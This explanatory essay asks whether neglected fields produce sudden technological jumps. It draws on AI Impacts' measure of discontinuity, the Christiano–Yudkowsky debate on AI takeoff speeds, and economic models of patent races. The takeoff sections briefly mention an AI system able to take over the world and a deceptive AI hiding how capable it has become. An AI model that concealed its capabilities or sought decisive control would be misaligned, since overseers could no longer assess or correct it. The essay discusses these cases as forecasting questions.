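# Few competitors and concentrated investment as predictors of sudden technological jumps

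## What counts as a technological jump, and what is said to predict it

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that arrives far earlier than the previous trend suggested. Ships, engines and computer chips have improved largely in small steps, and people could often have predicted the next few from past progress. Jumps are occasional exceptions, and the usual example is the atomic bomb of 1945. Some researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that jumps happen mostly in areas where few people had been investing money or effort. When many well-funded groups compete to improve the same thing, they argue, someone makes each small gain as it becomes possible, which leaves no large gain for a single group to make. Many companies now spend heavily on AI, so if the claim is right, AI should advance in predictable steps rather than in a jump like the atomic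 bomb.

Whether AI progresses gradually or suddenly affects how much warning people get. When AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, offered bounties of $50 to $500 for historical examples of abrupt progress, Discover magazine explained that a steady rise in AI could give societies time to adapt, while the sudden appearance of a very capable system might cause huge problems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the consequences of each path. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to abilities that transform the world.) If progress were gradual, people would notice drastic change before it became dangerous. They could test systems slightly weaker than humans and involve governments, though no single actor would be in control. If progress jumped, safety measures would have to be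 ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever held the first very capable system would control what came next. People who expect gradual progress therefore have more reason to work on government and company policy, while those who expect a jump have more reason to solve the technical problems early.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and AI Impacts made the claim prominent in this debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a continuous acceleration was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. A forum user asked in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019) why no established researcher had answered Christiano and AI Impacts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the claim, and in a 2021 exchange with Christiano he compared the arrival of transformative AI to that of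 the atomic bomb.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came. Its researchers take a metric, meaning any quantity whose progress one can track, such as the tonnage of the largest ship or the error rate on a test. They work out how fast the metric had been improving and then how long the old rate would have needed to deliver the new gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains a worked example. Five years ago the best value was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The old trend would have taken 100 years to add those 200 units, and they took 5, so the jump is 95 years:

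(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected gain all at once has a jump of zero years, even if the graph shows a sharp rise. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred.

Estimating the earlier rate takes most of the judgement. The researchers assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. They take the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they think relevant, and reconsider the choice at each new data point. They need at least two earlier points to establish a trend.

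The size of a jump can depend a good deal on the assumed shape of the trend. In the worked example, two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of one per cent. If growth is exponential at that rate, the jump shrinks from 95 years to about 81. The difference is much larger for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous iron steamship of the 1850s. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if the trend was exponential. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

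For this reason AI Impacts also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Two innovations in cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from raw cotton, do not qualify. Measured by pounds of cotton per person per day, the innovations of 1747 and 1788 each look like jumps of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts thinks that its own ignorance of earlier machines could easily explain them. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend.

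A jump is also different from an acceleration. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 miles per hour a year after that. AI Impacts still found no jump of ten years or more when it measured the records against a single straight line, though it found four small ones when it split them into several lines. Its researchers normally keep the old trend after one surprising gain and recognise a new, faster one after two in a row. By this standard, very rapid progress in AI is not in itself a jump if progress was already rapid.

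The measure divides by the earlier rate of progress, so the same gain counts as a bigger jump where progress had been slow. If the metric in the worked example had been rising by 20 units a year, a gain of 200 units in five years would be ten years' progress, a jump of only 5 years, which AI Impacts would not record. Progress is usually slow in a field where hardly anyone is working, so some association between neglect and jumps follows from the arithmetic alone. The association is still useful to forecasters who want to know where trends will fail, but it is weaker evidence than it looks for any particular account of how rivals smooth out progress.

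### Few competitors, little prior effort, a sudden concentration of spending

People who make the claim use "neglected", or words like it, to mean at least three things. A field may have few competitors, meaning few independent actors with serious resources trying to improve the same metric. It may have had little prior effort, meaning that little money or labour has gone into the metric so far, from anyone. Or the neglect may end in a sudden concentration of spending, in which one actor spends so much more than before that it comes to control most of the effort in the field. The atomic bomb fits all three descriptions, so it cannot show by itself which of them matters, but other technologies fit some and not others.

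Particle accelerators are a field with few competitors and a great deal of prior effort. Only a handful of laboratories can build a machine at the highest energies, but governments have funded nearly all of them for decades. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in particle energy or in two related measures.

Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at low temperatures, had the opposite combination of little prior effort on the compounds involved and, very soon, many competitors. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory found superconductivity in a copper oxide, a kind of material that almost nobody had examined for it. Laboratories in several countries began working on copper oxides within months. The 1986 material was 26 years ahead of the trend in the maximum temperature at which materials superconduct, and a related compound found in 1987 during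 the rush that followed was a further 140 years ahead.

The *Great Eastern* is also an example of concentrated spending in an old and crowded industry. Shipbuilding was centuries old and had many rival yards, but one British company put its capital into a single ship far larger than any other afloat.

These cases are ambiguous because each depends on how the field is defined. Physicists had been searching for better superconductors since 1911, so the prior effort was small only if the field is copper oxides and not superconductors in general. Shipowners had long competed over the cost and speed of carrying goods and people, but few of them wanted size for its own sake, so the effort to increase size before the *Great Eastern* was perhaps not so large. Anyone who tests the claim has to define the field before looking at the result. Otherwise they can always explain a jump afterwards by choosing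 a part of the field that had received little effort.

A field may have seen little prior effort because investors overlooked a known opportunity or because the opportunity is new. For the bomb, AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests the opportunity was new, since the United States tried to build the weapon almost as soon as anyone there realised that it was feasible. Having more investors would keep known opportunities from being overlooked, but it is less obvious that it would have made the discovery of nuclear fission gradual.

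### The choice of metric

Comparing a new device with a trend requires first choosing a metric. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a better cotton gin might affect, including the amount of cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount each worker processes in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries to workers, and the value of cotton. A new machine could greatly improve one of these and barely change another.

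Whether the atomic bomb counts as a technological jump depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first nuclear weapons about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of mass. It finds no clear progress in energy per dollar, since an early bomb seems to have cost at least as much as the TNT that would have released the same energy. The evidence on cost is thin. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, while the figures for nuclear weapons include more, and there is no long series of earlier prices from which to calculate a jump in years. So nobody has shown that the bomb suddenly made explosions cheaper.

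Which of the two metrics is right depends on what people wanted from a bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asked why anyone should measure explosives by weight if the aim was to blow things up cheaply. She guessed that progress is smoother on measures closer to what people care about, because people search hard for improvements there and there are plenty of small ones to find. She also saw that the bomb might be an exception. One aircraft can deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs takes many aircraft and crews, which cost much more than the bombs. A metric that included the cost of delivery might therefore show a more abrupt gain than energy per dollar does, and it would be closer to what an air force cares about. The effect on the chance of winning the war would be a better metric still, but nobody knows how to graph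 it.

AI Impacts later sorted its metrics along these lines. A *feature* is a good quality that falls well short of the purpose of the work, such as ship size or the brightness of a lamp. A *performance proxy* roughly captures the purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day for a gin. A *value proxy*, such as the price of books, approximates the value of the whole endeavour, all things considered. If Grace's guess is right, features should jump most often. The claim about neglect also implies this, because fewer people spend money on a feature for its own sake.

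The freedom to choose a metric also makes it possible to cheat. One can construct a measure so that it contains a jump. AI Impacts excludes such measures, giving as an example the average weekly delivery of seltzer to one researcher's street during the period when her household discovered which shop sold it most cheaply. One can also look back at an upheaval and search for a measure that shows nothing unusual. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the gradualists, arguing that progress may look continuous in retrospect, once somebody has found the right thing to plot, and still be abrupt by the measures people cared about at the time. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A graph of its IQ shows the same steady growth in the year it goes from 5 to 15, which results in a paper in a minor journal, as in the year it goes from 66 to 200,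 which transforms society.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also differ over which measure of AI progress to watch. Christiano forecasts that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before it doubles in any one-year period, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky replies that output could stay on its old path while the underlying technology raced ahead, because regulators may keep useful but imperfect AI products off the market and a deceptive system might hide how capable it had become. If he is right, smooth growth in output up to the last moment would be weak evidence about whether AI itself had advanced smoothly, and a sudden break in output would not prove that the technology had jumped.

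## Why rivalry and steady effort should make progress gradual

A poor version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds the poor version first. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* relies heavily on this observation. The essay is about AI, but most of its reasoning would apply equally well to engines or medicines. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of the AI debate from Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued with Yudkowsky about it in 2008.

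The argument is that people work hardest on the qualities they care about, so they find improvements in those qualities early. Before anyone makes a great advance, someone will have made a slightly smaller one that brings most of the benefit, so the great advance will add little.

A developer who holds out for a complete advance can expect to lose to a rival who did not wait. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI system capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum for a system that merely transformed the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. He applied the same reasoning to military power. A rival could have spent less, sooner, to gain a large military advantage, and then used it to seize the more ambitious project.

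Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated these passages in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that one can nearly always find an earlier, slightly worse version of any technology by searching hard enough. But he denied that the earlier version usually has most of the later one's value, and much of their disagreement is about this point.

### Qualities that people aim for

Humans look like a counterexample to gradual progress, because chimpanzees are close relatives with most of the same brain structure, yet none has come close to building a power station. Christiano replied that natural selection was not selecting for the ability to build power stations. It changes a species gradually in the traits it selects for, while other abilities can change very quickly as by-products. He argued that technology behaves the same way, since qualities that engineers are not trying to improve often change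 rapidly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve steadily.

Yudkowsky thought that this explained away the evidence too easily. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities over their ancestors at once, a fairly small change to a brain must be able to produce many abilities together, whatever the process that finds the change was aiming at. He also objected that Christiano treated smooth progress as the normal case and gave a reason to discount each exception, without arguing separately for the norm.

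This second criticism is fair. Jumps in qualities that nobody is trying to improve do not show that jumps are rare in qualities that people are trying to improve. The argument also has to assume that there are many small improvements to find. Grace made the same assumption when she guessed that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most. It is plausible for ships and engines, which have thousands of parts that someone can make slightly better. But it has to be judged separately for each technology, because more effort can uncover small improvements sooner only where they exist.

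### The falling-cost model

Grace also offered an economic explanation that does not depend on how many small improvements there are. In it, possible projects vary in cost and payoff, and each gets a little cheaper every year. A project that is an excellent bargain this year was probably a good bargain last year, so somebody would have done it then. The remaining projects are those that have only just become worth doing. A new technology might still be suddenly very good, but only if it was also very expensive, so it would not suddenly be very good value for money.

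Consider a project that is worth 100 and costs 200 today, with the cost falling by 5% a year. After *t* years the cost is 200 × 0.95^*t*, which drops below 100 in the fourteenth year. If people are paying attention, someone does the project then and gets back slightly more than they spent. The return can be much larger if nobody starts until later:

| Year in which someone starts | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
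|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 97.5 | 1.03 |
| 24 | 58.4 | 1.7 |
| 34 | 35.0 | 2.9 |
| 58 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

If the idea first occurs to someone after roughly 58 years, when the cost has fallen to about 10, the project returns ten times its cost all at once. The arithmetic is the same whether people had never thought of the idea (late discovery) or knew of it and did not look into it (late attention). The size of the surprise depends on the length of the delay and how fast the cost was falling. If the cost falls 5% a year, a tenfold return takes about 45 years of delay after the project first becomes worthwhile. If the cost halves every year, it takes little more than three. The same period of inattention therefore surprises forecasters much more in a field where costs are falling fast.

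The model limits how much value a project can return for its cost, but not how suddenly performance can improve. A project that costs 990 million and is worth a billion fits the model, yet its results could still look very abrupt on a graph of speed, size or explosive power. Performance improves smoothly only if there are smaller projects worth doing along the way. This matters when one government or company can pay for something that nobody else could afford, because the model does not rule out a rich actor paying the full cost of a sudden jump.

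Grace rejected the idea that the atomic bomb was this kind of purchase, although it was both abrupt and extremely expensive. The opportunity was new, so nobody had considered the project in earlier years and turned it down as too expensive. The bomb is therefore a case of late discovery, and the model's reasoning that someone would have done the project last year does not apply to it.

The model also works without rivals, since one investor who checked every project every year and had the money to act would produce the same steady progress as a hundred competing firms. Rivals matter because they make it less likely that everyone misses the same opportunity. If each firm has a one in five chance of noticing a given opportunity in any year, a single firm will take five years on average to notice it. If ten firms look independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 11% in one year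 (0.8 to the tenth power) and about one in a thousand over three years. The calculation fails if the firms are not independent. For example, if all ten have learned from the same textbooks that something is impossible, they are no more likely than a single firm to notice the opportunity.

### Innovations and industries

A week after their first debate, Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano that a basic question was whether very advanced AI would be more like an innovation or more like a performance measure across a whole large industry. Christiano agreed that this described the difference between them, and built his general view of technology around it. In his account, an innovation starts with a few people and can improve very quickly, but from such a low level that it has little effect on the world. As it becomes useful, it attracts money and workers and turns into an industry that advances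 through many modest improvements. In his view, big jumps occur in areas where few people work, and usually take those areas only to levels that are not very important. He thought the two facts were connected, because an area that matters little attracts few people.

Progress should be gradual partly for a statistical reason. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions, the good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. Suppose each contribution adds one unit on average, give or take one. A field with one contribution a year could easily advance by nothing or by two units. A field with a hundred will advance by about 100 units, give or take 10, because the error grows only with the square root of the number of contributions. The uncertainty falls from 100% of the total to 10%. Christiano believed that this was already happening in deep learning, the method behind most current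 AI, where each successive design change was having a smaller effect than the last.

Yudkowsky accepted the mechanism for at least one quantity, world economic output. He called it one of the smoothest measures he knew, because it adds up more small things than almost anything else and because production has many stages, so a large improvement in one stage is soon limited by the next. He doubted whether important technologies resemble world output.

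Having many people in a field makes progress gradual and predictable only if no single idea accounts for most of the gain. If one of the hundred contributions in the example turns out to be worth 300 units, the year's progress is about four times what anyone expected, and the other ninety-nine do not smooth it out. The calculation also assumes that the contributions are independent.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that does not work until somebody tells its builders about one technique for stabilizing training. Christiano replied that this would happen constantly to individual projects, but not to the best systems in the field, whose builders have already made the easy improvements. His reply is convincing where the technique is widely known, because the leading builders will have tried it. It is less convincing for an idea that nobody in the field has had yet, because the best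 systems could then improve just as suddenly when someone finds it.

### The Wright brothers

Yudkowsky's favourite example of an important innovation was the Wright Flyer, the aeroplane of 1903. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Large industries were already spending money on ways to travel, but this did not lead to gradual progress towards powered flight. In his view, most of the money in a big field goes to well-explored areas, while the decisive prototype often appears in a less explored one, where there is too little investment for two groups to be trying the same thing.

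Christiano answered that the Flyer was not yet important. Aeroplanes had to get much better before they had much effect, and aviation became an industry as they improved. He thought this was also why so few people had been working on flight in 1903. In a follow-up conversation among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger asked whether the reply was about the value the Wright brothers had personally captured.

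Bensinger's question rests on an important distinction between what a prototype earns its inventors and what it is worth to the world. If it earns them little but is worth a great deal to everyone else, the small number of people working on it does not show that it matters little. But Christiano's point does not depend on the inventors' earnings. If aviation affected travel only after years of further work, the cost and speed of travel would not have jumped in 1903, even though the ability to fly did.

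His reply works less well as a prediction. It requires an area's importance to attract workers before the great improvement happens, so they must foresee that importance. The Flyer was too weak to count against the gradualist view. But an innovation that was already powerful in its first version, in an area nobody had thought worth entering, would combine few competitors with a large effect. Christiano claims that such cases are very rare. That claim has to rest on the historical record, because the definition of an innovation does not guarantee it.

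### Thresholds, new science and secrecy

Yudkowsky's more general objection is that a precursor may contain 95% of the final technology and have almost none of its impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. A nuclear reactor illustrates the point most clearly. Its behaviour depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. With a factor of 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 5,000 generations, while with a factor of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, it grows about 150-fold.

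Christiano claimed that whatever a decisive system could do, earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same thing, only more slowly or less well. He had no strong view about what proportion of the technology those earlier systems would contain. He also thought that the first version of a new technology usually arrives somewhat before it would be a very big deal, so people get to watch it become one. His example was the first AI programming assistants, which he considered almost useless in 2021.

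This moves the claim away from the precursor's parts, where Yudkowsky's examples are the strongest objection, but it does not deal with thresholds. Below a threshold there is no weaker form of the function to sell, so no one can profit from building one early. If a hundred rival firms had reactors just short of criticality, all of the reactors would produce almost no power. Competition can still make progress more gradual if people know roughly where the threshold lies, because rivals will try to cross it as soon as they can afford to, and the first version to cross may be barely worth having. Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version comes first still holds, but whether that version has most of the value depends on the technology.

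The argument for gradual progress fails in a different way when a project depends on a recent scientific discovery. In the falling-cost model, a project's cost declines a little each year while people watch. A discovery can take a project from impossible to affordable almost overnight, so there are no earlier years in which someone would have done it as a marginal investment. More scientists might have discovered nuclear fission sooner, for example, without making the discovery gradual.

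Secrecy can make gradual progress look like a jump to outsiders, who see only the releases. Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, and in comparing AI programming assistants he distinguished the last one a company had released from the unreleased versions in its laboratory. Christiano thought the usefulness of such products would rise smoothly, with the size of each step set by arbitrary decisions about when to release. Commercial rivalry gives companies a reason to release early, to earn revenue, and a reason to keep quiet, to avoid imitation. In military projects, the fear of imitation is usually much stronger than the reason to release early.

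### How late a crowded field can be

These arguments leave open how often many capable people overlook something valuable. Yudkowsky thought it happens often. He used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but few yet know. He argued that the gradualist view rules out secrets about the route to a transformative technology. On that view, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the key approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million, because many powerful actors would already know that the approach would be profitable. He thought this world of smart people in economic equilibrium had some narrow precedent in industries with fierce competition and steady improvement, but was not normal for great moments in technology. He allowed that historians may pay too much attention to the exciting cases.

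Yudkowsky offered financial markets as evidence. In September 2021 prices swung sharply around Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, although he had read about its troubles several weeks before. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid-19 and the American mortgage crisis. Far more people can trade shares than can build cars or computer chips. If so many investors with money at stake still react late and abruptly, he saw no reason to expect wise industrial investment to make the economic effects of AI arrive early and smoothly. Christiano noted only that the market as a whole had fallen 1.5% over a few days, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own lesson. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in companies close to Evergrande.

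The comparison with financial markets is weaker than it looks, because a share price is a forecast and should change at once when the news changes, whereas factories and machines take time to build. An abrupt fall in price does not by itself show that investors were careless. Yudkowsky's example can still show that a crowd of well-funded people may take weeks to act on public information. In the worked example above, where costs fall by 5% a year, a delay of a few weeks would add less than 1% to the return, and even a two-year delay would add only about 11%. Financial markets therefore give little reason to expect large jumps in slow-moving industries with many investors. They give more reason to expect jumps in a field where costs halve every year, since two years of inattention would leave a fourfold return for whoever noticed first.

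Christiano's claim allows for investors missing some opportunities. He said he would be surprised to see research produce something worth much more than it cost, but that a return of ten times the cost would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked well. On this point, the gradualist claim is about how often large bargains occur and how large they are. A single example cannot refute it, and supporting it requires a count of cases.

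Christiano also explained what he meant by neglect. Yudkowsky had compared spending on "better software" in general with the small team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. Christiano answered that overall investment in software is irrelevant to Go, where rapid progress was possible because hardly anyone had been investing in Go itself. For a similar jump to give someone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, people would have to be neglecting that goal, not just pursuing it in slightly the wrong place. This claim is more about prior effort than the number of competitors, and it depends heavily on the word "slightly". If people are looking far enough from the right place, their effort may do nothing to use up the gains available there.

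The argument also assumes that spending rises at a fairly steady rate. Christiano acknowledged that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending leapt from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year. Rivalry does not prevent such a leap and may encourage one, since each competitor has a reason to match the others. If ten companies all multiplied their budgets in the same year, they might finish it level with one another but far ahead of the trend. A smooth trend also does not prevent one company from gaining a lead. Yudkowsky pointed out that chip manufacturing advances through many small innovations and enormous investment, yet it still gave an advantage to Intel and later to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

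## What economic models of research races predict

Economists have long modelled rivalry between inventors as a patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention, the first to finish wins a prize, and the others usually get nothing. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces the debate behind these models to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly and unusually high profits. Arrow showed in 1962 that a firm that already has a monopoly may invest too little, since a new product would partly replace profits it already earns. Both wrote about how much firms innovate, but the claim about jumps concerns how large each advance is, which most patent-race models do not address directly.

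### How soon a discovery arrives

In the simplest model, each firm makes the discovery at a constant rate *h* per year, whatever the others do. With *n* firms the combined rate is *nh*, so the expected wait until one succeeds is 1/(*nh*). If *h* is 0.1, a single firm takes ten years on average and ten firms take one year. Adding firms also makes the date easier to predict, because the standard deviation of the wait equals its average.

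If the rate of success is constant, a firm that has worked on a problem for nine years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless and attributes this property to the assumption that the time to success is exponentially distributed.

The winner's lead also shrinks as rivals are added. After one firm succeeds, the next success comes 1/((*n* − 1)*h*) years later on average, which is ten years with two firms and about thirteen months with ten. The real lead may be shorter still, because rivals learn from the first success that the problem has a solution. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) quotes a history of the transistor, according to which perhaps 25 organisations could have made one by the end of 1947 simply from knowing that it was possible.

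Firms also decide how much to spend, and here two well-known models disagree. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays its whole research budget at the start. If it spends *x*, it discovers at a rate *h*(*x*), and its expected profit is

*V* × *h*(*x*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*

where *V* is the prize, *a* is the combined discovery rate of its rivals and *r* is the interest rate. Once there are at least two firms, each spends less as more join. An extra pound costs a pound whoever wins, and it is less likely to decide the race when there are many other runners.

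Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation of Loury's paper, had firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Apart from a fixed entry cost, the expected profit becomes

(*V* × *h*(*x*) − *x*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*)

and each firm now spends more as rivals join. A crowded race ends sooner, so a high annual budget does not have to last as long. Castañeda (1993), in a survey of patent-race models, attributes the whole difference to the way the two models treat costs.

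The table shows an example with invented values, not results from either paper. The discovery rate rises with the square root of spending, the interest rate is 5%, and the prize in each model is just large enough that two competing firms each have a discovery rate of 0.1.

| Case | Firms | Spending per firm (two-firm level = 100) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 100 | 5 years |
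| More firms, same budgets | 10 | 100 | 1 year |
| Firms pay at the start (Loury) | 10 | 35 | 1.7 years |
| Firms pay as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 10 | 160 | 0.8 years |

With more firms, discovery comes sooner in both models, since in Loury's the extra firms more than make up for the smaller budgets. But this result depends on limiting each firm to a single project. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run several projects at once, and in their model total research does not depend on the number of firms. Their result holds only when the firms compete fiercely on price.

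### What an earlier date does to a jump

In all these races, the prize is the same size no matter who wins it or when. Adding rivals therefore makes the discovery come sooner but does not split it into smaller ones.

Competition that speeds up a discovery can make the jump slightly larger by AI Impacts' measure. Suppose a discovery adds 200 units to a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year. The metric ends up 90 years ahead of trend if one firm takes ten years to find the discovery, and 99 years ahead if ten firms find it in one year.

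Rivals do reduce jumps if there is a long series of similar discoveries to make. A single firm that finds a 200-unit improvement every ten years on average sets a trend of 20 units a year, so no improvement can be more than ten years ahead of the trend. Ten such firms set a trend of 200 units a year, so no improvement can be more than one year ahead. This supports the gradualist claim. As in Grace's falling-cost model, though, the result depends on steady effort rather than the number of competitors, and the prediction holds only where there is a record of similar discoveries.

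### Head starts

The number of competitors may itself be a result of the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that in memoryless models no firm can ever pull ahead, so all of them compete hard until the end. They instead let a firm's chance of success grow with its experience. In their example, one firm starts slightly earlier, and both work at the same fixed intensity. The research would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if they both stayed in to the end.

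Under these conditions the later firm drops out at once, however small the head start. The earlier firm will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on it will certainly stay, and the later firm would lose money by staying too. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the earlier firm has no reason to give way. The later firm would have had some chance of making the discovery first if it had stayed, but it could never have become the more likely winner.

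Several competitors can stay in the race if a follower is able to leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways this can happen. Research may have stages, so that a follower who gets lucky in the first stage moves ahead of a leader who is still stuck in it. Or firms may learn about each other's work only after a delay, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, even the slightest lead is again enough to make the other firms drop out.

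A field may therefore have few competitors because everybody overlooked it, or because many firms considered it and left when somebody else was ahead. The prior effort could be small in the first case and large in the second. Secrecy can hide progress from outsiders, as Yudkowsky emphasised, but it can also keep rivals in a race that they would abandon if they could see how far behind they were.

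### Rivals who choose their risks

Firms choose what kind of project to attempt as well as how much to spend, and the kind of project affects the size of advances. Dasgupta and Maskin treated the quality of a project's result as a random draw. In their model, society benefits only from the best result, since nobody needs the second-best way of making something, and the firm with the best result takes the whole reward. The two economists asked whether two competing firms would choose the projects that are best for society.

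In their example, one firm has a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its rival can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. If both use the narrow range, each firm's expected winnings are 2.33, counting a loss as zero. If the rival switches to the wide range, its expected winnings rise to 2.61 and the first firm's fall to 2.28. The expected quality of the better result rises from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain to society of 0.22. The rival gains 0.28, and the difference is the first firm's loss. Because the rival gains more than society does, it will sometimes pay for a gamble that costs more than it is worth to society.

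Dasgupta and Maskin proved that competing firms take too much risk whenever very good results are common enough, as they are in this example. This affects jumps considerably, because the expected gap between the two firms' results is a third of a unit if both choose the narrow range and a whole unit if both choose the wide one.

They also found that rivals choose projects that are too alike. Two firms with the same approach are no more likely to succeed than one. A firm that tries something different makes it more likely that somebody succeeds when the usual approach fails, but much of that benefit goes to others, so the firm gives it too little weight. Similar projects keep rivals close together, but they also leave other approaches for a newcomer to find.

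Neither result shows that adding rivals makes research riskier or more uniform, because Dasgupta and Maskin kept the number of firms at two and compared the firms' choices with the social ideal. *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, models changes in competition. In its model, stronger competition leads firms to develop a greater variety of projects and duplicate less, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If that is right, a crowded field leaves fewer approaches unexplored than a concentrated one.

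How much risk a firm takes also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in a long race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one, as a losing sports team gambles late in a match. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* contains a similar result for a two-stage race, in which the leader also invests more than the follower.

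An earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), explains how gambling by the laggard can widen the gap. Two laboratories have equal budgets, and each must pick one of two research paths. If they pick the same path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader prefers this, because it has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a longer lead. The laggard wants to take a different path, even a worse one, because it cannot catch up on the same path. Suppose the better path works half the time and the worse one 40% of the time, independently of each other. If the laggard takes the worse path, it gains a step on the leader in 20% of periods and loses one in 30%, so on average it falls further behind.

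Cabral's result holds only when the two paths are almost equally promising, because if one path is clearly better, both firms will choose it. It also covers only two firms. He compared the problem to sailing, where the leading boat in a two-boat race can copy its rival's course, and he suspected that races with more boats would be more complicated.

*Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, by Cabral and Anderson, finds in its model that patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both also take risks when the race is close, and a dominant player then emerges quickly. These models give a reason to expect larger jumps in some contested fields than the gradualist argument allows, particularly from firms that have fallen behind.

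### The leader's margin

Suppose *n* actors each make one independent attempt at the same thing. The likely size of the gap between the best and second-best results depends on how common very good results are. Dasgupta and Maskin noted that research races depend on the statistics of extreme values. The following figures are an original calculation and do not come from the papers above.

| Distribution of results | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
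|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Exponential (in units of the mean) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pareto, index 2, minimum 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

The normal distribution is the bell curve, which describes adult height fairly well. It has a thin tail, meaning that results become rare very quickly as they get better. With more attempts, the best results crowd together and the leader's expected margin shrinks. The gradualist argument depends on this pattern. The exponential distribution has a somewhat fatter tail, and the expected margin stays the same however many people try. In the Pareto distribution, one result in four is above 2 and one in a hundred is above 10. More attempts make it more likely that somebody finds something extraordinary, and the expected margin grows.

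A few enormous successes greatly raise the Pareto averages, so the ratio between the two best results better describes a typical race. In half of all races the winner is less than 41% better than the runner-up, and in a quarter it is at least twice as good. These proportions are the same for ten attempts as for a hundred, so adding rivals does not reduce the chance that one actor at least doubles everyone else's result.

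A jump is measured against past results rather than rivals' results, but the margins by which new records beat old ones behave much like leads over rivals. If attempts are normally distributed, a new record beats the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on average when the old record equals the mean, but by only 0.37 when the old record is already two standard deviations above the mean. If attempts are exponentially distributed, the average margin is the same whatever the old record. With the Pareto distribution, a new record is on average twice the old one, however high the old one was. Prior effort therefore makes the next advance smaller only if the distribution has a thin tail, as the normal does.

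Rivals' choices can also change these margins. Going from ten normally distributed attempts to a hundred cuts the leader's margin by a third, but if competition also led everyone to take 50% more risk, measured by the standard deviation, the margin would return to its original size. Choosing similar projects narrows the margin. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.75, it halves, although the whole field then does well or badly together.

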